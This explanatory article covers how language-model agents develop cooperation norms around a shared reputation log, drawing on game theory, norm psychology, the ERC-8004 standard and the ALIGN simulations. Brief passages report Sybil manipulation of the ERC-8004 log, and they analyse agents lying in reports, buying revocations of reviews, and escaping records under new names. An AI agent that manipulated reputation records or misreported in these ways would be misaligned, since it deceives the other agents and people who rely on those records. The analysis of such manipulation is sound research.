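# How language-model agents form social norms around a shared reputation log

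## What a shared reputation log is, and when a habit becomes a norm

A shared reputation log is a record of how the members of a group have behaved. Every member can read it, and some or all of them can add to it. The members may be AI agents, which are language models that pursue a goal, keep a memory and act over many steps. Such agents increasingly deal with other agents they have never met, and a log lets them judge a stranger by how it treated others. The log may also change how agents behave, because an agent that reads enough judgements can work out what the rest of the group approves of and adjust its own conduct. If all the agents do this, the group may end up with a social norm that nobody wrote down.

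### Four agents, three rounds

Four agents, A, B, C and D, play the donation game, a standard test of cooperation between strangers. In each round, one agent is randomly chosen as the donor and another as the recipient. The donor can give up *c* points to give the recipient a larger number, *b*, or refuse. If *c* is 1 and *b* is 5, each gift takes 1 point from the donor and adds 4 to the group's total. No pair meets twice, so a recipient can never give to its donor in return. After each round, the recipient writes an entry in the log.

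| Round | Act | Change in points | Entry in the log |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A gives to B | A −1, B +5 | "A gave without hesitating. A good partner." |
| 2 | B refuses C | none | "B refused me right after taking a gift from A. Nobody should do that." |
| 3 | D must choose whether to give to B | ? | ? |

D knows about B only through the log, which gives D a reason to refuse B. If D had been randomly paired with A instead, the log would have given D a reason to pay. Helping those who have helped others is called indirect reciprocity, because any return for A's gift would come from C or D, not from B.

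D's choice can also affect whether it receives gifts later. Giving takes 1 point from D and a later gift would add 5, so D gains on average by giving if that raises its chance of receiving one later gift by more than 20 percentage points. To estimate that chance, D has to predict how A and C will judge what it does. If D refuses B, its reputation will suffer if the others hold every refusal against the refuser, but not if they think B deserved it, which theorists call a justified refusal. D can't tell from the payoffs which view the group will take, and its only evidence is what C wrote.

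### What the log holds and who may write in it

The same three rounds could be logged in several forms. A log of raw acts would hold entries such as "B refused C". A log of scores might hold each agent's gifts minus its refusals, which puts A at 1 and B at −1. If D now refuses B, D also drops to −1, and a reader who sees only scores cannot distinguish D, who refused a refuser, from B. A reader of raw acts could find the difference by looking up B's past, provided it already had a view on refusing refusers. An evaluative message reports an act and judges it in ordinary language, so it can supply that view along with the fact. Researchers often call such messages gossip, and Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026) built a simulation around them in *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*.

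A public log for AI agents already exists outside the laboratory. ERC-8004, a draft standard for Ethereum and similar blockchains (public ledgers that no single party controls), went live on 29 January 2026. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that the log held over 150,000 feedback records on three blockchains by 13 May, when data collection ended. Each record stores a score and two free-form tags for what the score measures, such as uptime, and may point to a longer file. Anyone may rate an agent except those who control it. Reviewers can revoke a review but not delete it, and anyone may append a reply.

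The first draft of *ERC-8004* (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025) had a stricter rule, which required the agent under review to authorise each client's feedback in advance. This gives an agent some power to keep critics out, but the open rule has had a worse problem so far. Xiong and colleagues flagged 59% to 91% of reviewers, depending on the blockchain, as fake identities acting together, and put the median cost of manipulating a reputation at under six US cents.

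A shared log makes it easier for all agents to hold the same opinion of each agent, which theorists call public assessment, but even an honest log does not guarantee this. ERC-8004 prescribes no rule for combining the feedback, and *Tempting the Agent* (2026) points out that different environments may combine the same records differently.

Still, a log does things that private memory and private messages cannot. If C had only remembered B's refusal, D would not have known about it in round three. If C had sent D a message, D would have known, but A would not, and B would not have known that D knew. With a shared log, B can foresee before it refuses that every later donor may read about the refusal. B can also read C's complaint and learn which standard it broke. The agents in Zhu and colleagues' simulation consult both a private memory of their own dealings and the public log, so they can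 check one against the other.

### Norms, conventions and habits

In *The Grammar of Society* (2006), the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri defines a norm by what people expect of one another. People prefer to follow a norm on condition that they hold two beliefs. The first, an *empirical expectation*, is that enough of the group follows the rule in a given type of situation. The second, a *normative expectation*, is that enough of the group thinks one ought to follow it, and may penalise those who do not. Brushing one's teeth in the morning is a common habit but not a norm in this sense, because nearly everyone would carry on if the neighbours stopped. Similarly, if fifty agents play the same game for a hundred rounds and nearly every donor gives by the end, the giving is a regularity but may not be a norm. It is a norm if the agents give because they expect others to give and to disapprove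 of those who do not.

The empirical expectation alone is enough to sustain a convention, which is a shared solution to a coordination problem, such as which side of the road to drive on or what to call a thing. A driver who finds everyone else on the right wants to drive there too, even if nobody would disapprove of doing otherwise. The donation game is different because a donor who fully expects everyone else to give still saves a point by refusing.

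The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) uses the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect, to show what a norm changes. Ordinarily, each player ranks exploiting a cooperator first, mutual cooperation second, mutual defection third, and being exploited last. Among players who accept a norm of cooperation and expect it of each other, mutual cooperation moves up to first and mutual defection to second, while exploiting a cooperator falls to third. The game now has two equilibria, mutual cooperation and mutual defection, in which neither player gains by changing strategy alone. The norm therefore makes cooperation a possible equilibrium but doesn't guarantee it, and if enough members stop expecting cooperation, the old ranking returns.

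In psychology, *A Focus Theory of Normative Conduct* (Cialdini, Reno and Kallgren, 1990) separates the *descriptive norm*, what most others do, from the *injunctive norm*, what most others approve or disapprove of. Bicchieri instead reserves "descriptive norm" for practices that rest on empirical expectations alone. In a log, entries that record acts are evidence of the descriptive norm in Cialdini's sense, and entries that judge acts are evidence of the injunctive norm.

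What people commonly do can differ from what they approve of. Cialdini and colleagues put handbills on windscreens in a hospital garage and observed 139 returning drivers. When the experimenters had covered the floor with litter, 41% of drivers dropped the handbill, compared with 11% when the floor was clean. When drivers first saw a confederate drop a handbill, the rates were 54% in the littered garage and 6% in the clean one. People generally disapproved of littering throughout, but this did little to prevent it in the littered garage. Similarly, a log full of refusals could lead agents to refuse, even if many messages condemn refusing.

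Cialdini and colleagues also expected a lone breach in a clean place to strengthen the rule by drawing attention to how clean the place was. The evidence for this is weaker. The drop in littering they found, from 14% to 6%, was not statistically significant, and a 2021 replication by Bergquist and colleagues, summarised in FORRT's *Social Norms*, found that even one piece of litter can lead people to break the rule.

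### What would count as evidence

An observer can call regular giving among agents a norm only after finding that the agents share an expectation about conduct, that they disapprove of breaches, and that their conduct changes when the expectation changes. The third finding does the most to distinguish a norm from other regular behaviour. *A structured approach to a diagnostic of collective practices* (Bicchieri, Lindemans and Jiang, 2014) addresses the same problem in the study of child marriage. A widespread practice may be a sensible response to incentives, a custom, or a moral rule that people would keep whatever their neighbours thought. Surveys cannot settle which it is, since one person may hold several of these motives at once, so the paper proposes manipulating expectations to see whether choices change.

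Testing whether a habit is a social norm is unusually easy with agents, because an experimenter can rewrite the log. The experimenter can show an agent an edited log in which most members refuse to give and nobody judges them badly for it. If the agent keeps giving at the old rate, it is following something like a moral rule, which it most likely learned in training. If it gives less, it was responding to the group. The experimenter can also edit only the acts or only the judgements, to learn whether the agent responds to expectations about what others do or about what they approve of.

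Measuring the shared expectation also takes care, because an expectation can correlate with behaviour and still be wrong. In an experiment by Bicchieri and Chavez, which Bicchieri and colleagues describe, one player proposed how to split $10 with another. One option was to let a coin decide between an even split and $8 to $2 in the proposer's favour. Proposers could earn a dollar by correctly guessing how many responders would call the coin flip fair. Those who expected more approval were more likely to choose the coin, but the average guess was 79% and the true figure was 52%. A log of published judgements might correct such an error, or might entrench it if agents post what they think the others want to read.

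Anagnou and Salge (2026) argue in *In Search of Machine Normativity* that definitions that presuppose human psychology will miss norms that machines maintain by other means. Instead of looking for expectations, they propose asking whether behaviour converges, whether the convergence disappears once agents can no longer reward or punish one another, and whether repeated runs under similar conditions settle on different behaviours. The last test is a useful addition because a pattern that is the same in every run may owe more to the model or the game than to anything that happened in the group.

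But their tests are also too permissive. A population of agents passes them by settling on a common name for an object, where a match earns 100 points and a mismatch loses 50. No agent needs to disapprove of anything, so Bicchieri would call the result a convention. The worry about psychology is also less serious than it looks, because Bicchieri allows beliefs and preferences to be dispositions to act, which need not be conscious, and offers the whole account as a reconstruction, not a description of how people deliberate. In that sense, an agent has a normative expectation if it acts as though others will judge it in a certain way, and acts differently when given reason to think they won't.

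### From log to norm

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy acknowledges that Bicchieri's account does not explain how the expectations come to match. A shared log might explain this, and the four agents show how it would work.

Somebody has to witness an act, as C witnessed B's refusal. C judges it by a standard that at first has to come from outside the log, such as C's training, its instructions or its own reasoning about the game. C publishes the judgement, and D reads it and learns something about B. A norm could form when D also treats the entry as evidence about *C* and uses it to predict how C and the others will judge D's own next act. D acts on the prediction, somebody witnesses that act, and another entry follows. If A writes that D was right to refuse B, every reader learns that this group accepts refusing an agent that has itself refused. After enough such entries, a newcomer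 could learn the rule from the log alone, without first being rebuked.

The sequence can fail at any point. A refusal that nobody reports does not enter the log, and a witness may lie. The sequence can also seem to succeed when it hasn't. If all four agents run on the same model, each can predict the others' verdicts from its own, without a log. Their entries would then agree from the first round, but because of their common training rather than anything the group had worked out.

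### Gossip and punishment among people

The best reason to expect published judgements to change conduct comes from human groups. In *Gossip Versus Punishment*, Wu, Balliet and Van Lange (2016) ran an online experiment in which 265 Americans played four rounds of a public goods game in groups of four, with new partners each round. Each participant received 10 points a round and chose how many to put into a common pot, which the experimenters doubled and split equally. Each point contributed returned only half a point to its contributor.

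Some groups could gossip, some could punish, some could do both, and some could do neither. Gossip meant sending free notes about a member to that member's next partners, and punishment meant spending 1 point to take 3 from someone else. People contributed 7.44 points a round with gossip available and 6.38 without it, a difference just short of statistical significance (p = 0.051). Punishment had no significant overall effect on contributions.

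Earnings differed more sharply. Participants who could gossip earned 64.3 points over the four rounds and those who could not earned 55.9, while the option to punish lowered earnings from 65.0 to 55.2. The gossip figures average over groups with and without punishment, and most of the gain arose where punishment was also possible. Gossip added 13.3 points in those groups, partly because people who could gossip punished less. Where nobody could punish, the differences that Wu and colleagues report imply a gain of only about 3.4 points.

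The effect of gossip also carried over to a later trust game with no gossip or punishment, where people from the gossip groups sent more points to strangers (7.9 against 6.4) and returned a larger share of what they received (40% against 32%). This would fit a norm that people had internalized, although *Gossip in the Dictator and Ultimatum Games* warns that people who behave well only to avoid rejection may cooperate less with later partners.

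One participant wrote, "This person only donated half their amount. Probably kind of a jerk." A reader learns what the person did and also that half is not enough. Wu and colleagues did not test whether this judgment drove the effect, and they concede that the mere chance to communicate might explain it. Gossip cost nothing by design, and the experimenters had to replace missing participants with a fixed strategy. The notes also went only to a person's next partners, so nobody could look up a stranger's whole history or see what the rest of the group thought of it.

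## Theory: when a public record can sustain cooperation

An agent that cares only about its own points will give up points for a good reputation if the reputation earns it more than it gave up. How much a reputation earns depends on who can see the record, how long the game lasts and how the group judges a refusal to give. Zhu and colleagues analyze these conditions for a version of the donation game in which agents alternate between donor and recipient, with a new partner each round.

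### The price of a refusal

Later points count for less, according to a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. A point in the next round is worth γ points now, and a point in the round after that is worth γ². The discount factor can represent the agent's patience, the probability that the agent will still be in the game next round, or the product of the two.

Suppose every agent can see every act, and all of them follow a grim rule. They give as long as nobody has ever refused, and after the first refusal nobody gives again. A donor who gives under this rule pays *c* now, receives *b* next round, pays *c* in the round after, and so on. The whole stream is worth

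−*c* + γ*b* − γ²*c* + γ³*b* − … = (γ*b* − *c*)(1 + γ² + γ⁴ + …) = (γ*b* − *c*) / (1 − γ²).

A donor who refuses gives up nothing and receives nothing afterward, so refusing has a payoff of 0. Giving is at least as good if γ*b* − *c* ≥ 0, or equivalently if γ ≥ *c*/*b*.

With *b* = 5 and *c* = 1, the threshold for γ is 0.2. At γ = 0.9, giving is worth 3.5/0.19, or about 18.4 points. At γ = 0.5 it is worth 2 points, and at γ = 0.2 it is worth nothing. At γ = 0.1 the donor would lose about half a point by giving, so it refuses.

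The threshold is low because the reward follows quickly. If each agent played only every tenth round, the condition would be γ¹⁰ ≥ 0.2, so γ would have to be at least 0.85. If a coin toss in each round decided who gives and who receives, the condition would be γ ≥ 2*c*/(*b* + *c*), which is one third in the example.

None of these conditions includes group size. In the survey *Cooperation in Large Societies*, Wolitzky (2022) similarly argues that in repeated games generally, if everyone sees everything, there is no obvious reason why cooperation should be harder for a large group than for a small one. But members of large groups rarely see everything, and a shared log is one way to change that.

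### A known last round

The result holds only when the game has no known end. Suppose everyone knows that the game lasts exactly three rounds. In round three, a good reputation can no longer help the donor, so it refuses. In round two, the donor knows that everyone will refuse in round three whatever the log contains, so it has no reason to protect its reputation and refuses too. The same reasoning applies to round one. Zhu and colleagues prove that cooperation unravels in this way for any fixed number of rounds, even with a perfect public record.

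Whether giving can be an equilibrium depends heavily on whether the agents know when the game will end. Giving can be an equilibrium in a game with slightly more than a 20% chance of continuing after each round, which lasts about a round and a quarter on average, but not in a game that everyone knows will last a thousand rounds. The proof assumes that every agent reasons flawlessly and expects the others to do so down to the last step, so it poorly predicts what real agents would do in the first of a thousand rounds. Still, if an experimenter tells simulated agents how many rounds they will play and they cooperate anyway, something other than fully reasoned self-interest must explain their cooperation.

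### Cooperation without a record

Without the log, only the donor and the recipient know what the donor did, and Zhu and colleagues conclude that universal refusal is the only equilibrium. They argue that the donor's choice cannot affect how anyone treats the donor later, because the recipient will never meet the donor again and nobody else knows about the act.

Kandori's *Social Norms and Community Enforcement* (1992) showed that a community can sustain cooperation even when each member knows only its own experience. The mechanism is contagion, in which each player cooperates until it meets a defection and from then on defects against everybody. If B defects against C, C defects against the next agent it meets, and defection spreads until an agent that knows nothing about B defects against B.

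This chain does not require any pair to meet twice. Zhu and colleagues' conclusion holds instead because of the size of the population. An endless game without repeat meetings needs an unlimited supply of agents, since a finite group would run out of new partners. Pei (2024), in *Community Enforcement with Endogenous Records*, explains that contagion fails in such a population because the chain has zero probability of ever returning to the offender. Players then need some information about their partners' pasts.

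In finite groups whose members do meet again, contagion can sustain cooperation in theory, but Kandori's version is fragile. A single mistake ends cooperation permanently. An agent that sees the first defection may also prefer to keep cooperating, because defecting would speed up a collapse that would hurt it too. Kandori's strategy overcomes this reluctance only if an agent loses enough by cooperating with a defector, and Pei (2023) notes in *Lecture 16* that this loss has to become implausibly large as the group grows.

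Ellison fixed both faults in 1994 by adding random amnesties, after which everyone starts cooperating again. The amnesties make the collapse of cooperation less severe, so players have less reason to slow it down and become willing to defect after someone defects against them. The threat of collapse can still be severe enough to deter the first defection. If players are patient enough, this works for any payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma, and it still works when players occasionally make mistakes.

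Cooperation in a large anonymous group does not survive a few members who always defect. Wolitzky describes this result, obtained with Sugaya, for groups in which each player has a small chance of being such a member. One more defector hardly changes what the others see, so an ordinary player loses almost nothing by defecting too. However patient the players are, the average payoff falls to roughly what universal defection would yield. The outcome is much the same when players can recognise one another, unless each pair meets often enough to enforce cooperation between themselves.

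Gossip restores cooperation in these models. If partners can tell each other what they think of every other member before they act, the information exchanged in each meeting grows with the size of the group, as it must for the group to keep track of everyone. This is the best theoretical argument for a shared log. A large population of AI agents will probably include a few that always refuse to cooperate, through a bug or malice, and contagion would not sustain cooperation in such a population.

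### Four ways to judge a refusal

An assessment rule turns a record of who gave and who refused into a reputation for each agent. In the simplest models, that reputation is either good or bad, and the rule updates it each time the agent acts as a donor. Four rules come up repeatedly.

| Rule | Gives to a good recipient | Refuses a good recipient | Gives to a bad recipient | Refuses a bad recipient |
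|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image scoring | good | bad | good | bad |
| Simple standing | good | bad | good | good |
| Shunning | good | bad | bad | bad |
| Stern judging | good | bad | bad | good |

In *How large language models judge and influence human cooperation*, Pires, Samson and colleagues (2025) write each rule as four digits, with 1 for good, and print the same code, (1,0,0,0), for shunning and stern judging. This must be a mistake, because they describe stern judging as treating refusal to help a bad recipient as good, which would make the last digit 1. Pacheco, Santos and Chalub (2006) define the rule the same way in *Stern-Judging*, the paper that named it.

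In the example of the four agents, B has refused C without cause, and D must decide whether to give to B. Under image scoring, D gets a bad reputation if it refuses, just as B did. Under shunning, D gets a bad reputation whatever it does. Only simple standing and stern judging let D refuse B and keep a good reputation. They differ on whether D can also keep it by giving to B.

The failure of image scoring gets worse over time. Suppose that donors give to good recipients and refuse bad ones, that an agent's reputation depends on its latest act, and that A refuses someone by mistake. In the next round A is a recipient, and its donor refuses it and becomes bad. When that donor is a recipient a round later, its own donor refuses it and becomes bad too. A regains a good reputation with its next gift, but the refusals continue indefinitely at one per round, and every new mistake starts another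 chain. If donors make such mistakes 1% of the time, half of them will be refusing after 69 rounds. Under simple standing, the agent that refuses A stays good and A gives at its next turn, so the mistake causes no further refusals. At the same error rate, refusals settle at about 2% of meetings.

*Social norms and group-bounded indirect reciprocity* recounts more general theoretical work that found the same weakness. Image scoring cannot stabilise cooperation once agents sometimes fail to give when they mean to. Clark, Fudenberg and Wolitzky (2019), in *Simple Records Support Robust Indirect Reciprocity*, add an objection that does not depend on mistakes. Under image scoring, a donor has no incentive to refuse only bad recipients, because the recipient's reputation does not affect the donor's future. A donor that wants a good reputation should give even to bad recipients, since those gifts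 improve its reputation as much as any others, while a donor that doesn't care about its reputation should refuse everybody.

A rule can also take the donor's own reputation into account. This gives eight situations to judge (two possible acts, two reputations for the recipient and two for the donor), and so 2⁸ = 256 possible rules. Ohtsuki and Iwasa searched systematically for rules that sustain cooperation despite errors and found eight, which theorists call the leading eight. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2026) write in *Indirect reciprocity beyond pairwise interactions* that under all eight, a good recipient deserves help and a good donor should refuse a bad recipient. That settles five of the eight situations, and the three left open give 2³ = 8 rules. Lin, Poupart and colleagues (2026) note in *The Reciprocity Gradient* that simple standing and stern judging are among the leading eight.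 Image scoring and shunning are not, because under both a good donor loses its good reputation by refusing a bad recipient.

The choice of rule can greatly affect how often players cooperate. Pires and colleagues modelled 100 players who copy whichever strategies earn more. Each donation gave the recipient five times what the donor gave up, error rates were 1%, and all players shared the same opinions of one another. In the long run, donors gave in about 96% of meetings under stern judging, 75% under simple standing, 51% under image scoring and 24% under shunning.

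The better rules need more information. To judge whether D was right to refuse B, a reader has to know whether B was bad, which depends on whether C was good when B refused it, and so on back to the start. Clark and colleagues doubt that many societies have such information. They show that records of each agent's own acts can be enough in some games, those in which an agent gives up less by cooperating when its partner cooperates too, as when animals mob a predator together. In the donation game, which is not one of these, a record that shows only how often B has refused, and not whom, cannot give agents a strict incentive to cooperate.

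A shared log that names both parties to every act contains the whole chain of past acts, so an agent could in principle trace it back. In practice, the agent would have to do this for every stranger it met or rely on the judgments that earlier readers left.

### A gap in the proof for gossip

Zhu and colleagues analyse a setting in which only the donor and the recipient see the act, and the recipient then publishes a message about it to the log. Their central theoretical claim, Proposition 3.5, is that cooperation can still be an equilibrium if γ ≥ *c*/*b*. The proof uses a strategy in which donors give to an agent until the log contains a report that the agent has defected, and then refuse that agent forever. Recipients truthfully report what the donor did, using only the labels "cooperate" and "defect".

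In the earlier example of D and B, the log contains a report against B, so D is supposed to refuse. If it does, B truthfully reports that D defected, and everyone refuses D from then on, so refusing is worth 0. If D gives to B instead, it loses 1 point but keeps a clean record, and its stream of payoffs is worth about 18.4 points at γ = 0.9. D will therefore give, as would any other donor in its place, so the threat that should have deterred B is not credible, which is the same flaw that image scoring has.

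Zhu and colleagues claim that their equilibrium is subgame-perfect, which means that each agent's plan must be its best choice after every possible history, including histories that should never arise. Their proof covers donors with clean records and donors with bad ones, but it omits the case where a donor with a clean record meets a recipient with a bad one. The proof is also wrong about B, which must still give to every recipient with a clean record under the strategy. No gift can ever restore B's own record, so B would lose a point each time and gain nothing. The strategy is only a Nash equilibrium, a weaker condition which requires that no agent gain by changing its plan alone. It meets this condition because nobody has to carry out the threat if everyone gives.

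Zhu and colleagues use punishment by the whole group in their proof for the case in which everyone sees every act, and it works there. In the gossip version it would solve D's problem, because after the first report of a defection everyone refuses everyone, and D has no reputation left to protect.

But it would give C a reason to lie. If C reports that B refused, cooperation ends and C loses its share of all future gifts. If C writes that B gave, cooperation continues, and C keeps a future worth 0.9 × 18.4, or about 16.6 points. B can foresee this and refuse without being punished. Punishment by the whole group can therefore work if acts enter the log automatically, but not if the victim has to report them.

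It is also easily derailed by mistakes. In a group of 100, fifty donors act in each round, and if each has a 1% chance of making a mistake, there is a 40% chance that cooperation ends in the first round. Wolitzky reports that, more generally, if the group can only reward or punish everyone together and outcomes are noisy, the patience it needs grows almost exponentially with its size.

A better repair is to let the reports contain more than a label. Suppose the entry on D reads "D refused B, who had refused C for no reason", and readers apply simple standing. D keeps its good standing and saves a point, so refusing B is D's best move. B can restore its standing at its next turn by giving to a good recipient. An offender therefore saves *c* by refusing and loses *b* one round later, and its payoffs after that are unaffected. The rule deters refusals if γ*b* ≥ *c*, the same threshold as before,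 but the punishment lasts one round instead of forever. Proposition 3.5 is therefore true, although the strategy in its proof does not establish it.

The entry does not strictly need to include the reason, because a reader who knows that D met B can look up what B had done. Including it saves each reader the search. Zhu and colleagues remark that labels alone often fail when agents need the context of a norm.

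Henrich and Boyd (2001) ask why anyone would punish non-cooperators when punishing lowers the punisher's own payoff. Members who cooperate but leave the punishing to others do better, so someone would have to punish them as well, and so on without end. In the donation game, by contrast, an agent punishes by refusing to donate, which saves it a point. Refusing harms only the agent's own reputation, and a rule that accepts justified refusals removes that harm.

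### Why anyone would report honestly

Even after this repair, C does equally well whether it lies or tells the truth about B, because its points are already settled when it writes and its message doesn't change how others will treat it. Zhu and colleagues conclude that honest reporting is compatible with the agents' incentives, which is correct only in the technical sense that C cannot gain by lying. A small bribe or a grudge would be enough to make C prefer lying, and if writing took any effort, C would do better to write nothing.

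Online markets have had this problem. Wolitzky cites a study of eBay in 2006 and 2007, when buyers and sellers rated each other. Sellers were especially likely to post a rating shortly after the buyer did, above all when both ratings were negative. This looks like retaliation, and fear of it would discourage honest complaints. In 2008 eBay stopped letting sellers rate buyers. A group of agents could also encourage honesty by judging the reporters, so that an agent loses standing when others contradict its entries. That requires a second witness or some other evidence, but the basic game provides only the donor's and the recipient's accounts.

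Agents may also try to edit their own records in a log. Pei models players who can erase each new entry about themselves before anyone else sees it. Such a player can always keep its current record, so its prospects never get worse, and once they can't improve any further, it has no reason to cooperate. Players who stay in the game long enough therefore almost never cooperate, however patient they are. This holds even if erasing an entry costs a little, such as a small bribe to the reviewer. If readers of the ERC-8004 log ignore revoked reviews and agents can buy revocations cheaply, that log would closely resemble Pei's model.

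An agent can escape a bad record by returning under a new name. It then can't be worse off than a newcomer, which limits how severely agents can be punished for their records. Wolitzky describes a remedy from work by Friedman and Resnick, in which newcomers always cooperate with established members, who sometimes defect against them. This makes starting over less attractive, but it also disadvantages honest newcomers.

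### When opinions differ

So far, all agents have shared the same opinion of each agent. If each agent keeps its own list instead, one mistake can lead to disagreements about other agents. Suppose C has mistakenly recorded B as good, while A regards B as bad. When D refuses to give to B, A considers the refusal justified and still regards D as good. C sees D refuse a good recipient and now regards D as bad. When C next has to give to D, it refuses, and A now regards C as bad for refusing a good recipient.

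How far such disagreements spread depends on the rule. Image scoring ignores the recipient's reputation, so disagreements about the recipient don't spread. Under simple standing they spread only when the donor refuses, because everyone approves of a gift. Under stern judging they always spread, because two observers who disagree about the recipient must reach opposite verdicts on the donor, whether it gives or refuses. Old disagreements never fade, and new errors add to them. If each observer makes a mistake in 1% of its verdicts, two observers will disagree about a quarter of the donors after about 17 rounds of the turn-taking game. In the long run they will disagree about half of the donors, as often as if they judged at random.

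Pires and colleagues modelled cooperation under several rules that they had inferred from the verdicts of language models. Of the rules compared, one close to stern judging produced the most cooperation when opinions were public, but almost none when they were private. A rule close to image scoring produced at most moderate cooperation, but cooperation fell much less when opinions were private.

The leading eight have the same weakness. Ohtsuki and Iwasa in effect assumed a central authority that observes everyone and assigns reputations. Lin and colleagues note that Hilbe and colleagues (2018), among others, replaced this authority with private and noisy judgements. According to *The evolution of indirect reciprocity under action and assessment generosity*, such work found that initial disagreements multiply and the leading eight become less effective at sustaining cooperation.

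Gossip can reduce disagreement. Pires and colleagues model it as a series of conversations, in each of which a randomly chosen agent adopts another agent's opinion. Disagreement shrinks as e^(−t), where t is the number of conversations per agent. After one conversation per agent, 37% of the original disagreement remains, and after three, 5% remains.

A shared log could bring agents to agree on each other's reputations in one step, provided that they all read it and judge by the same rule. Recording verdicts and reasons as well as acts therefore helps. The verdicts don't have to be correct. If everyone wrongly believes that B is bad, refusing to cooperate with B causes no dispute, and the others keep cooperating with each other while B loses the benefits.

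### Many norms are stable

None of these results shows that a group with a log *will* cooperate. If everyone else refuses to give regardless of what the log contains, a donor who gives loses a point and gains nothing. Universal defection is therefore also an equilibrium, as Zhu and colleagues acknowledge for their gossip game. Wei and colleagues find that in games where several players contribute to a common pot, always defecting is stable under every assessment rule.

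A group can also cooperate and still have a bad norm. Suppose a donor gets a bad record unless it destroys *k* points of its own each time it gives, which benefits nobody. A donor that ignores the rule and gives nothing saves *c* + *k* now and loses *b* in the next round, so it complies if γ*b* ≥ *c* + *k*. With *b* = 5, *c* = 1 and γ = 0.9, the group can make donors destroy up to 3.5 points per gift. Each gift creates a net gain of only 4 points, so the norm could consume nearly everything that cooperation produces without any single agent gaining by breaking it. By the same arithmetic, a group could enforce a rule that only gifts to certain agents count.

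The title of Boyd and Richerson (1992) states the general point: *Punishment allows the evolution of cooperation (or anything else) in sizable groups*. Dal Bó (2007), in *Social norms, cooperation and inequality*, proves a related result for patient agents who meet at random: a self-enforcing norm can support any outcome that benefits everyone. That requirement is weak, since in the prisoner's dilemma it allows one player to take almost the whole gain while the other does barely better than if both had defected.

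Whether a rule sustains cooperation can depend on the reputations players start with. Wei and colleagues identify 128 rules for three-player games that, each with a matching strategy, sustain a high level of cooperation. All of them require players to help when both partners are good, and require a good player to stop helping when exactly one partner is bad. But 12 of the 128 have a tipping point. If too few players have a good reputation at the start, almost everyone ends up with a bad one, and the group stays that way.

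Competition between groups may favor better norms. In Pacheco and colleagues' model, groups with different rules compete, and selection leads to stern judging. AI agents would benefit from a similar process only if groups with different norms competed and somebody copied the norms of the groups that did well. Within a single group, the theory does not predict a good norm. Wolitzky observes that theorists usually assume players reach the equilibrium they want, and knows of no work on how large groups do so in repeated games. Which norm a group adopts may depend mainly on what its agents expect of one another when the log is still empty.

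## Simulations in which agents publish judgements of one another

Zhu and colleagues built a simulation called ALIGN (Agentic Linguistic Gossip Network) in which language-model agents start with an empty log and fill it with judgements of one another. The agents play the donation game with partners they never meet twice. Zhu and colleagues instructed them to care only about their own points and did not tell them to cooperate.

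### From an act to an entry in the log

Suppose ALIGN draws John as the donor and Kate as the recipient. John's prompt contains the rules, a record of its own past encounters, both agents' current points and the complete public log. John answers "cooperate" or "defect" and adds a short justification. If it cooperates, it loses 1 point and Kate gains 5.

Only Kate sees what John did. She picks one of five tones (praising, neutral, mocking, complaint or criticism) and writes a message of fewer than 150 words. A neutral message might record only that John paid 1 and Kate received 5. In Zhu and colleagues' examples, a mocking message suggests that the donor is "building a secret stash", and a criticism warns others not to trust the donor.

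The message stays in the log permanently. Both agents also write private reflections on how to earn more and can reread them later. In their next encounters, each has a new partner. Kate is now a donor and John a recipient, and John's partner can read Kate's message before deciding whether to give.

In the comparison groups, the same agents play without a log. Recipients publish nothing, and donors read in the prompt that nobody else will see what they do.

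### Giving with and without the log

Zhu and colleagues tested eight models from 2024 and 2025, which they divide into chat models and reasoning models (those that work through a problem at length before answering). Each group had nine agents, and the discount factor γ was 0.99. The table shows the share of encounters in which donors gave, with standard errors after the ± sign. These indicate how much the average might vary between repeats of the experiment.

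| Model | No log, no known end | Log, no known end | Log, known last round |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1, thinking mode | 0.00 | 1.00 ± 0.00 | 0.00 |
| o4-mini | 0.00 | 0.98 ± 0.02 | 0.02 ± 0.01 |
| Kimi-K2-Instruct | 0.00 | 0.73 ± 0.16 | 0.00 |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 0.00 | 0.69 ± 0.24 | 0.00 |
| GPT-4o Mini | 0.36 ± 0.08 | 0.99 ± 0.01 | 0.96 ± 0.02 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, non-thinking mode | 0.00 | 0.94 ± 0.02 | 0.00 |
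| LLaMA 4 Maverick | 0.00 | 0.94 ± 0.03 | 0.54 ± 0.15 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.08 ± 0.03 | 0.60 ± 0.22 | 0.00 |

In the game with no known end, the log raised giving under every model, from an average of about 5.5% to 86%. For most of the models, the increase is far too large to be chance.

Some of the averages combine runs with very different results. Zhu and colleagues report five random seeds per setting, but the published rates are consistent with between three and six runs, depending on the model. For Qwen3, they are consistent with four. Everyone gave throughout one of these runs, nobody gave in another, and donors gave in 97% and 81% of encounters in the other two. The same model under the same rules therefore reached both outcomes that the theory allows, universal giving and universal refusal. By Anagnou and Salge's proposed test, this is a sign that something in the group's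 history mattered. The runs probably differed only in who met whom, since the temperature setting of 0 removes most of the randomness from a model's answers.

The log helped less in a second game, a prisoner's dilemma in which five agents meet in pairs and both partners choose at the same time. DeepSeek-V3.1 in thinking mode again went from no cooperation to full cooperation, and o4-mini went from none to 95%. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite reached only 23% and LLaMA 4 Maverick 17%.

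In an investment game, one agent sends another some of its points, the points triple on the way, and the receiver decides how many to return. DeepSeek in thinking mode invested nothing without a log and 70% of its points with one. Kimi-K2 invested nothing in either case.

The fourth setting is a market with six sellers and six buyers. If a buyer orders a customised product and the seller delivers high quality, the seller earns 2 points and the buyer earns 3. If the seller delivers low quality instead, the seller earns 3 and the buyer earns nothing. Only buyers can publish reviews. When the agents ran on DeepSeek in thinking mode, the reviews raised high-quality production from 11% to 99% and customised orders from 8% to 95%, and both buyers and sellers earned more.

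Buyers earned more with reviews under all eight models, but sellers earned less under four of them. Kimi-K2 sellers delivered high quality 99% of the time, but buyers trusted them with a customised order 38% of the time, and the sellers' average earnings fell from 1.05 to 0.76 points. Three of the four declines, including this one, could be due to chance, but the decline for GPT-4o Mini sellers, from 1.06 to 0.87, is well outside the margin of error. When only one side can write in a log, the standard it enforces may mainly benefit that side.

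### Do the agents give because it pays?

If agents give in order to earn a good reputation, they should stop when a reputation is worth too little. In theory this happens when everyone knows which round is the last, and when γ is below 0.2.

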